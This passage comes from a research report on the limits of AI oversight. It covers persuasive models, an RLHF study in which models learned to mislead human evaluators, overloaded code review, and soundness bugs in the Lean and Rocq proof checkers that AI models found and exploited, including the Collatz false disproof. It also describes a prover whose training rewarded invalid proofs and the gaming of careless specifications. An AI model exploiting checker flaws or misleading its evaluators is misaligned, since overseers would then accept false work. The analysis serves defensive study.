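|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
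| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a comparison within a single experiment. In the same kind of comparison, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. During coaching, the debaters practised against the model, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the model would have said in their place. They gained about one point, which is within the margin of error.

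The models normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no longer more persuasive than the debaters, and they made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted the average change of opinion closely (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75).

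None of these results measures false acceptance, because a policy position has no correct answer to score against. Someone who changed their mind after learning a true fact counts the same as someone who changed it after believing a false claim. The participants also earned nothing for being right, and there was no second speaker to object.

Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A judge who has only the claims to go on would probably have the same trouble. In a debate, both sides can produce claims equally fast, which should cancel some of the advantage of volume, but perhaps not all of it, because a lie can take one sentence to tell and five to refute. Word limits help, but the slowed models were still as persuasive as some of the best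 debaters in the world.

The models also changed people's behavior. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had gone when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a reviewer only has to be convinced at the moment of approving a program.

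### Wrong answers under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured false acceptance in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings.

The researchers trained small models to answer two-choice questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and to write programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

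| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, a model of human verdicts on such questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, a model of general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of percentages covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training made the models more convincing but barely changed their accuracy. In the first row, the freelancers did worse than chance after the training.

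The evaluators made more mistakes even though they put in at least as much effort. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, making more mistakes after the model's training.

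Evaluators accepted wrong programs because their tests missed the errors. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, and the researchers designed the training reward to mimic this. The trained model then produced wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. The sorting program that loses repeated numbers would pass in the same way, because it sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly and an evaluator in a hurry may never try a list with two equal numbers.

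Evaluators had the same time limits before and after the training, so the increase comes from the outputs. The limits may explain part of the high starting rates, since a QuALITY story takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. But no evaluator had longer, so we can't tell how many wrong answers they would have caught with another ten minutes.

### What the re-analysis changed

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that it differed from ordinary RLHF. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer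 the question. It therefore learned to sound right because it couldn't learn to answer correctly. When they re-ran the training, the model settled on one letter, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the story setting that used general chat preferences, this time with a newer model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased during training, rather than falling as it had before. When they removed part of the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

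The programming result has held up better so far. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't re-run the programming training or repeat any of the human evaluations.

In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replied that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters have no time to check long documents. This is true of many raters. But the original paper didn't mention either choice, so a reader would have taken its results as evidence about training in which the model at least sees the question's source.

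The story results are still useful evidence about people, though they are now poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. The evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned only to sound right, and an overseer who doesn't trust the generator has to plan for such a model. The results also fit Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate in consultancy.

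### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the usual evidence that tired people judge badly. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on parole boards over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two food breaks. At the start of each session they ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a break.

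Danziger and colleagues suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals did take less time, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for favourable rulings. The number of cases heard since the break also predicted rulings better than the time elapsed, though the two are hard to separate.

This explanation works only if the cases late in a session resembled the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived and the judge didn't know which case came next. Critics objected that the order of the cases was more likely to have caused the pattern. For example, if prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last and to lose, favourable rulings would decline through every session even if the judges never tired.

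Another objection does not depend on an unusual ordering of cases. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. As Collins explains in *The "effect is too large" heuristic*, Glöckner supposed that judges stop for a break when the next case looks too long for the time left. A judge with six minutes left would then hear a typical refusal but postpone a typical favourable case until after the break. This lowers the favourable rate just before the break and raises it just after, even if the judge is perfectly rational. Glöckner's simulation produced an effect about as large as the original.

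However, the judge would have to guess how long a case will take before hearing it, and Danziger and colleagues say the clerk gave the details only when the prisoner appeared. Collins also doubts Glöckner's explanation. Stafford, in Mind Hacks' *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016), concludes that the simulation makes the original reading less certain but doesn't settle the matter. Lakens, in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, says we should dismiss the finding because no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large.

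It seems best not to rely on the parole study. Even if the effect were real, nobody knows which prisoners should have gone free, so the study could show only that the judges were inconsistent, not how often they were wrong. A tired reviewer's default also depends on the job. The easy option for a parole judge was to refuse, which in AI oversight would mean more false rejections, whereas a code reviewer's easy option is usually to approve. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, points out that writers on AI in law often cite the hungry-judge effect as a reason to use automated decision aids, and thinks it too doubtful for that. The same objection applies to citing it as a reason to prefer proof checkers.

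None of the debate experiments measured whether judges become less accurate over a long session. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for fatigue, but in the human persuaders, and found that they didn't become less effective over several conversations in a row. A proper test for judges would give them items with known answers, in random order, over a full working day, and compare the wrong answers they accept early in the day with those they accept late.

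### More code than people can review

Reviewers may also fail because there is too much to read, whether or not they are tired. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technical head asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

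By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Compared with early 2025, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
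| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. The number of reviews with a comment grew about 1.7-fold, about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with a comment each month throughout, and nearly all the extra work was approvals without comment. This looks more like reviewers having a fixed amount of careful attention than like exhaustion, though He and colleagues measured only the load, not how reviewers felt or how well they read.

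The company's records showed no damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about level, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have caught little, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. Faults may also remain in the code, since nobody reverses a change until they notice something wrong with it. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss many defects and that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

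The company had in effect shifted part of its trust from human reviewers to language models without measuring how many bad changes each would accept. A model that reviews another model's code may also share its blind spots, as the juries of similar models did. This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so others may have shifted less of their trust.

### What helps, and what doesn't

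Paying people for correct verdicts helps little if they are already trying. Wen's readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, used all their time, and were still misled, even though they had practised on warm-up examples and the researchers had checked their skill. Knowledge of the subject may protect people a little more. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Neither team taught evaluators to recognise the particular tricks that had fooled others, which would be a fairer test of training.

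Rest is a sensible precaution, but the evidence on fatigue is too weak to estimate how many errors it prevents. It also wouldn't have solved the software company's problem, because a rested reviewer still can't read twice as much code carefully. More reviewers or fewer changes would have helped.

Several judges per item help with occasional lapses, but they can make things worse when the generator has learned what people fall for. If three evaluators each accept a wrong answer with probability p and err independently, the majority accepts it with probability

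p²(3 − 2p)

In Wen's first setting, individual evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. If three evaluators made independent errors and the majority decided, they would accept 37% of wrong answers before the training, a small improvement over a single evaluator, but 72% after it, which is worse than a single evaluator. Requiring all three to accept would lower the 72% to 28%, but only if their errors were in fact independent.

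Evidence that a program can verify helps more, as the quotation checks in the debate experiments suggest. Some of the convincing answers in Wen's study rested on invented quotations. A checker like Khan's would have marked these as unverified, though it would have passed genuine passages quoted misleadingly. The students could run the programs they were judging, which gave them better evidence than quotations, but they chose the inputs themselves and had time for only a few. The APPS dataset's tests, which average 34 per problem and were written without a time limit, exposed faults that the students' own tests had missed. A hurried reviewer is still easy to fool with a program that works on every simple example, unless a critic names an input on which it fails.

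## Errors in proof checkers and the search for them

A proof checker's kernel applies its checks consistently, but people wrote it, and if they left out a necessary check, it accepts every proof that exploits the gap. For decades this mattered little, because the people who wrote proofs wanted them to be valid. But training that rewards a generator for accepted proofs also rewards invalid proofs that the kernel accepts. In 2026, language models began to find gaps much faster than people had.

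### How a small kernel limits what must be right

CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, is one of the best-known uses of a proof assistant. It comes with a proof in Rocq (formerly Coq) that the machine code behaves as the C program prescribes, as long as the program does nothing that C leaves undefined. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what else has to be correct for that guarantee to hold.

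In Rocq, as in Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Just as the number 5 belongs to the type of natural numbers, a proof that every list can be sorted belongs to the type "every list can be sorted". The kernel only checks that an expression has the type its author claims, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a program doesn't multiply a number by a word, so nobody has to trust the tactics that built the expression.

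Two further checks keep paradoxes out. The first, the guard condition, applies to proofs by induction, which are written as functions that call themselves. The proof for a list of ten numbers may use the proof for a list of nine, but if it could use the proof for the same list of ten, it would be circular and could prove anything. The kernel therefore has to check that each call is on something smaller. The second check sorts types into levels called universes so that no type can contain itself. A type that did would allow a relative of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Monniaux and Boulmé report a number of critical bugs in both checks. Users can also switch the checks off, though CompCert never does. Without the guard condition, a proof of False takes only a few lines. A separate program, coqchk, re-checks finished files and can list where the checks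 were switched off.

### What lies outside the kernel

Rocq's kernel is slow at the long calculations that some proofs contain, so its developers added two faster evaluators, one of which compiles the calculation to machine code. Both are complex and have had critical bugs. One bug confused the alternatives of any type with more than about 256 of them, which allowed a proof of False that later appeared on a satirical website.

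Lean also lets a proof run compiled code and trust the answer. While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the two answers contradict each other, so anything can be proved from them, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and for this one it showed an extra axiom that stood for the compiled calculation. A user who looked only at the check marks in the editor would have missed it. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

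A verified program also has to be translated out of the proof assistant before anyone can use it, and this step can introduce errors. Rocq translates most of CompCert into the programming language OCaml, which an ordinary compiler then turns into an executable. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example in which the proof assumes a constant is below 10 but the OCaml code sets it to 11, so the theorem doesn't apply to the program that runs. CompCert's developers avoid assumptions of this kind, and Monniaux and Boulmé know of no fault in the translation step that made CompCert produce wrong code.

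Proof checkers also depend on correct arithmetic. Lean uses a library called GMP for very large numbers, and since September 2026 building Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or later, because bugs in earlier versions can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Rocq had a worse problem of its own in 2019 and 2020, when three releases multiplied large integers incorrectly on 32-bit machines. Users of any checker also have to trust the operating system and the hardware.

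The files a checker reads can also be used to attack it. Proof assistants store checked proofs in compiled form and read them back later. In older versions of coqchk, a specially crafted file could crash the checker or make it run the attacker's code. The Lean Language Reference warns of a similar weakness in lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through Lean's kernel without validating the format of the files.

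### What one proof of False does

A contradiction lets someone prove any statement in two steps. Suppose someone has proved both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any statement Q. Since not-P rules out P, Q must be true. Q could be the claim that a program never leaks a password, or the claim that it does.

Once a generator can prove False, the kernel's acceptance no longer guarantees that the generator's proofs are valid, because any of them might hide a use of the contradiction. Other people's proofs that don't use the flaw are still valid. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory to a security mailing list, points out that some certification standards accept formal proofs as evidence that security software or avionics are correct, and that nobody should rely on such evidence from a flawed kernel until a repaired one has checked it again.

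That second check takes little work compared with human review. A machine can run every stored proof through the corrected kernel, perhaps overnight, and the proofs that relied on the flaw will fail. A company that discovers its reviewers shared a mistaken belief last year has no comparable way to find the verdicts that belief affected.

### The record before 2026

Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate from Sozeau and colleagues that "on average, one critical bug has been found every year in Coq". The developers' own list, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones from about twenty years in version 8.20, or more than two a year. But the list also covers mistakes in libraries of axioms, in the command that reports a theorem's assumptions, and in coqchk. The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, concerns the parts of Coq that evaluate expressions.

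Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, has estimated its rate at about one such bug a decade. But in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, he writes that for all he knows someone will discover a monstrous new bug tomorrow. The two rates are hard to compare because they depend on what each project counts as critical and on how many people look for bugs. Neither rate measures how often a checker gives wrong verdicts, since a bug may sit in the code for ten years without affecting any proof.

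Some errors remained in proof checkers for years. One gap in Rocq's universe check dates from May 2006. The developers closed it in August 2019, then found a variant that the repair had missed. They rated the risk of triggering it by accident as moderate. In their list of errors, they more often rate an accident as unlikely or note that the exploit needs a plugin or a hand-made file.

People found these bugs in various ways. Enrico Tassi ran coqchk over a large mathematical library, which exposed constraints that Rocq had failed to store. Pierre-Marie Pédrot was investigating why the kernel rejected some valid input and found that it also accepted some invalid input. In other cases, a developer read an ordinary bug report and worked out how to turn the fault into a proof of False.

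None of the entries names a published theorem that turned out false because of a bug. This is decent evidence that such cases are rare, because people rebuild their libraries with each new version and would notice if an important proof stopped working. Monniaux and Boulmé also think it highly unlikely that a kernel bug would let a wrong optimisation into CompCert by accident, because CompCert's designers would have had to trigger the bug unknowingly, in code innocent enough to pass inspection, and the fault would have to be rare enough to survive testing. Monniaux and Boulmé explicitly assume that the designers weren't trying to prove anything false.

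An AI system can also exploit a bug without trying to. Rute (2025) describes one case in *A better Lean checker*, a forum discussion from May 2025, involving a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. Because of a bug outside the kernel, some proofs that used a common search tactic never reached the kernel, yet the theorems appeared to have passed. As far as anyone knows, the model had no plan to cheat, but its training rewarded any proof that passed. In this case the false acceptances did get into a real project, since DeepSeek had counted invalid proofs among the model's successes.

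### Language models look for proofs of False

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Rocq and Lean for flaws, with tips from experts. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The tips about Rocq were more precise, so this difference is not clear evidence that Lean is more reliable. Rocq's developers have published a record of twenty years of past bugs, which is a good guide to where the next ones might be. A contributor to an older forum thread, *What do you think of axioms?*, had named advanced uses of the guard condition and the module system as likely places for bugs, and Opus 4.6 found most of its proofs in those two areas.

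Security advisories from VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software vulnerabilities, describe two errors in how Rocq checked its guard condition. In the first, which affected versions before 9.2.0, the check missed some recursive calls when one recursive function was passed to another, so it could accept a circular definition. The developers introduced the second error in version 8.20 and fixed it in 9.2.0. Both errors allowed a proof of False without unusual axioms.

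In August 2026, Red Hat Bugzilla recorded a flaw in Rocq's kernel that involved no mistake in the mathematics. A user may switch off the universe check inside one module, and the kernel should switch it back on afterwards. But the kernel kept two copies of the setting and restored only one, so Rocq reported that the check was on when it was off. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* lists every version up to 9.2.0 as affected, and according to the August report, no fix was available.

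Lean's clean result didn't last. On 22 July, its developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only with a program that ran inside the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The next release followed six days later because of the Collatz affair. Then the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) listed five soundness bugs, including the two that the July releases had already fixed, and a possible sixth. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) announced more fixes to the kernel and the runtime (the code that manages memory while Lean programs run) and urged all users to upgrade.

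Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, removed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after a search with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) explains each one.

The first error was in the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, mean the same thing. Its test never matches expressions that differ in meaning, but it sometimes misses a match, so it may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. To save time, the kernel grouped matched expressions and treated everything in a group as equal, so the result of a comparison depended on which comparisons it had already made. A carefully built input exploited this to produce an induction rule that behaved differently from its stated form.

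The second error concerned the separation between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must stop people from storing a number in a proof and reading it out again. Otherwise, one proof could hold 0 and another 1, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel tests whether something is a proposition. When this test couldn't decide, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, so the kernel skipped the safeguard.

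The third was in Lean's runtime and had nothing to do with logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, enough to count to about four billion. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its limit, so that the runtime reused memory the kernel still needed. The attacker could then produce a proof of False.

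All three errors required a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean would never encounter them. This is little reassurance for AI oversight, where the generator supplies the input.

Lean versions 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 together fixed at least eight soundness bugs within about eight weeks. Opus 4.6 had found none a few months before. Better models had since searched Lean, and the developers found more bugs in their own review after the first reports, so Lean probably didn't get worse over the summer. One model's failure to find exploitable bugs with imprecise tips had been weak evidence that the kernel had none. It would be better evidence if much stronger models also failed, though nobody can yet say how many bugs remain.

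### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. Lean's kernel accepted it and reported no unproved assumptions. The file also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. By the usual standards for formal proof, the file had settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

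Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault was in how the kernel handled certain data types. In Lean, people define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, is a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested, because the type "tree" appears inside another type, "list". To check it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees" and checks that type.

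Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their data uses. When the kernel built the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters along with the expressions written in their place, so it never type-checked those expressions. An attacker could therefore write an ill-typed expression there, such as one that treats a value of one type as a value of another, and use it to construct a proof of False.

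Ordinary Lean source code can't reach the gap, because the part of Lean that translates it checks the same spot first. But Lean also lets users write programs that pass definitions directly to the kernel, and then only the kernel checks them.

Nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel skipped, and should have rejected the file, but it had a different bug. When an expression picks one field out of a structure, the checker has to confirm that the value is a structure of the named type, and nanoda didn't compare the names. The file put an expression with mismatched names in the spot the official kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted it, even though neither had the other's bug.

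Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's checker had a fix for it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. So nanoda accepted the file only in a version that was about a week out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only recently become available.

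On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour later, and Breitner reviewed it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes the repaired release and is dated the same day. The flaw had been public for three days, but nobody had identified it.

The error was caught impressively fast, but the choice of theorem helped. People who hear that a short AI-assisted file has refuted the Collatz conjecture will suspect the checker and start looking for a bug. If the same exploit had supported a claim that a compression library never reads past the end of its buffer, the claim would have sounded plausible. People caught this error because they already had an opinion about the answer, and they won't have one about most of what an AI system might submit to a kernel. De Moura expects more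 such errors, and Brossard quotes him as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

### Comparator

Checking a file from an adversary takes more than a sound kernel. In his 2025 post, Rute gave an example of a file that redefines the plus sign as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this, since 1 × 0 is 0, and so does lean4checker. Rute proposed an official tool that would start from a statement written by the person who wants the proof. Lean's developers later built one, called comparator, originally for a mathematics competition between AI systems. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and replays it outside, and Lean's manual recommends it for high-risk proofs.

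According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator exports the results in a plain format so that it never has to load compiled files from the generator. It compares the theorem and every definition the theorem uses with the user's own version, and confirms that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. If the user asks, it also replays the proof through nanoda.

Comparator stops the plus-sign trick, and it would have stopped the DeepSeek proofs because they never became theorems that comparator could find. It also blocks attacks that need to run inside the kernel's process, such as the one Hulin found. Of the five soundness bugs in the notes for version 4.33.0, only two affected comparator users. One was the Collatz flaw, which affected them because the bad definition survived the export.

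The developers call checking with Comparator the gold standard, but its reliability depends on several conditions. The sandbox has had at least one weakness, for which Comparator's documentation describes a workaround. The user must not have opened the generator's file earlier, since that file could have altered the user's own statement. The libraries that define the terms in the statement must not contain deceptive definitions. If both Lean's kernel and nanoda are in use, at least one of them must be correct. The documentation's example configuration switches nanoda off, which leaves only the official kernel.

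Proof checkers are under the most pressure during training, when a thorough check may be too slow to use. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Bailey argued that a complete replay suits a famous result or the claims of a paper, but takes too long inside the training loop of an AI system. A company that trains a prover may therefore use a quicker, weaker check during training, when the model tries millions of proofs, and save the thorough one for the finished product. The model would then learn to exploit whatever the quick check misses. Comparator might reject those proofs later, but the training spent on them would already be wasted.

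### How independent the checkers are

A second checker, like a second judge on a panel, helps most if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Of the 49 fixed bugs on the Rocq list, 23 did not affect coqchk, at least nine did, and the record for the rest is missing or unclear. Coqchk avoided 16 of the 23 because it lacks the fast evaluators in which they occurred. Lacking them also makes it slower on proofs that need a lot of calculation. VulnCheck describes a flaw that Rocq's developers have left unfixed, where the built-in report on a theorem's assumptions misses a false proof that coqchk rejects.

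The two best-known alternatives to Lean's official kernel are Nanoda and Carneiro's Lean4Lean. Nanoda is a separate program written in another language, while Lean4Lean is written in Lean and its treatment of data types is ported from the official kernel. The table shows how four flaws in official Lean affected them.

| Flaw in official Lean | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | free of it, but an older version accepted the file through another bug | affected |
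| Remembered comparisons | rejected both known exploits | not reported |
| Test for propositions | affected | believed unaffected |
| Memory counter | unaffected | runs on the same runtime |

Lean4Lean copied the Collatz flaw along with the code. Nanoda copied no code, and its different programming language protected it from the memory bug, but it still accepted the false proof that relied on the test for propositions. The release notes don't include an explanation. One likely reason is that Lean has had no complete official specification for people to follow when writing checkers. Rute remarked in 2025 that one existed only "sort of". Someone who writes a new checker therefore has to learn many details from the official kernel, and can easily copy its mistakes about the rules.

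Requiring both the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda to accept every proof would have protected a user from the known exploits of three of these four flaws. Adding Lean4Lean would probably have covered the fourth. De Moura concludes in his postmortem that independent checking still works, as long as people keep every checker up to date, while Brossard concluded that re-checking had not been enough.

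Two checkers with unrelated bugs would almost never accept the same invalid proof if it were an honest mistake. But an adversary can look for one bug in each checker and build a file that passes both, as happened with Collatz. Each additional checker makes the search harder, but how much harder depends on how many bugs it has and how quickly its maintainers fix them. The Lean FRO, the non-profit behind Lean, has promised to pay for more checkers and more testing. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, already offers several more checkers that users can run by hand.

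### Proving the kernel correct

People can also use formal proof to verify the checker itself, by proving that its kernel accepts only valid derivations. Monniaux and Boulmé describe how Sozeau and colleagues wrote a large part of Rocq's kernel in Rocq and proved this about it. Carneiro's long-term aim for Lean4Lean is similar, though the work was unfinished when Rute made his proposal. Such a proof must still assume that the logic is consistent, for the reason Gödel gave, but it could catch ordinary omissions. If a kernel fails to type-check part of a definition, an attempt to prove that it checks every part should get stuck there, and the author would have to repair the code to continue.

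A proof of this kind covers the kernel as a mathematical object. To run the kernel, someone still has to translate it into an executable program, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that the target language of that translation would have to be trusted as well. An error in the runtime, like the one in Lean's memory counter, could still make a verified kernel give a wrong verdict even if it applied every rule of the logic correctly.

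## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a kernel without a single bug will accept a proof that a useless program meets a careless specification. Suppose somebody leaves out the second half of the sorting specification and asks only for ordered output:

∀ l : Ordered(sort(l))

If a specification requires only that a program return an ordered list, a generator can meet it with a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. A list is ordered if no entry is smaller than the one before it, and an empty list has no entries, so the proof takes one line. The kernel accepts the proof, and this is the correct verdict because the statement is true.

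The kernel treats words like "sort" only as labels. If somebody replaced "sort" with "f" and "Ordered" with "P" throughout the file, the kernel would carry out the same steps and produce the same result.

The defect is easy to spot here because the whole specification fits on one line. It is harder to spot inside a definition. A specification may look right because it requires Rearrangement(l, sort(l)), but if Rearrangement is defined to mean only that both lists contain the same numbers, regardless of how often each appears, the program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 still meets it. An impossible assumption is even worse. A theorem about every list with fewer than zero entries holds for any program, since there are no such lists.

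A specification can also be too strict. If Ordered required each entry to be strictly larger than the one before, no program could sort 2, 1, 2 without losing a number, so the kernel would reject every honest attempt at a proof.

People can test a specification much as they test a program. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how engineers build verified software, uses the example of a program that decides whether text fits a pattern. The pattern `a*b` stands for any number of a's followed by one b. One check is to prove that the formal definition of a match accepts "aaab" for `a*b` and rejects "ab" for `b*`. For more assurance, the survey connects the program to a theory of such patterns that other people wrote separately, so a mistake would have to appear in both to go unnoticed.

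One could check the sorting program's specification by asking which outputs it allows for the input 2, 1, 2. The full specification allows only 1, 2, 2. A specification that requires only an ordered output allows infinitely many lists, including the empty one, and the generator can produce any of them. A specification that allows only one output can still be wrong, but one that allows an obviously bad output needs repair.

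### Audits of verified software

Several teams have searched for faults in software that came with a machine-checked proof. The best-known search tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that Yang and colleagues published in 2011 and that writes random C programs. Testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. According to Ringer and colleagues, Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler. It did find bugs in the part of CompCert that read the C source, which had no proof at the time.

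The counts don't give comparable error rates, because GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and do more. Still, errors in CompCert's verified optimisations would have had a good chance of showing up in the same test, and none did.

CompCert's theorem connects mathematical models of C and the processor. If the model of a processor instruction is wrong, the proof is valid for the modeled processor but not for the real one. Monniaux and Boulmé report that CompCert has had bugs, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. They list both models among the places where errors could enter. They also say that processor instructions are hard to model correctly, though extensive testing catches mistakes in those models.

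One of their examples is a small program that is proved in Rocq to return "true" but returns "false" when it runs. The program calls a function f twice with the same input and compares the answers. In Rocq's logic, as in mathematics, a function always gives the same answer to the same input, so the proof is easy. But the file also contains an instruction to replace f in the finished program with OCaml code that returns the number of times it has run. The first call returns 1 and the second returns 2. The theorem is about the mathematical function, not the OCaml code that runs under the same name.

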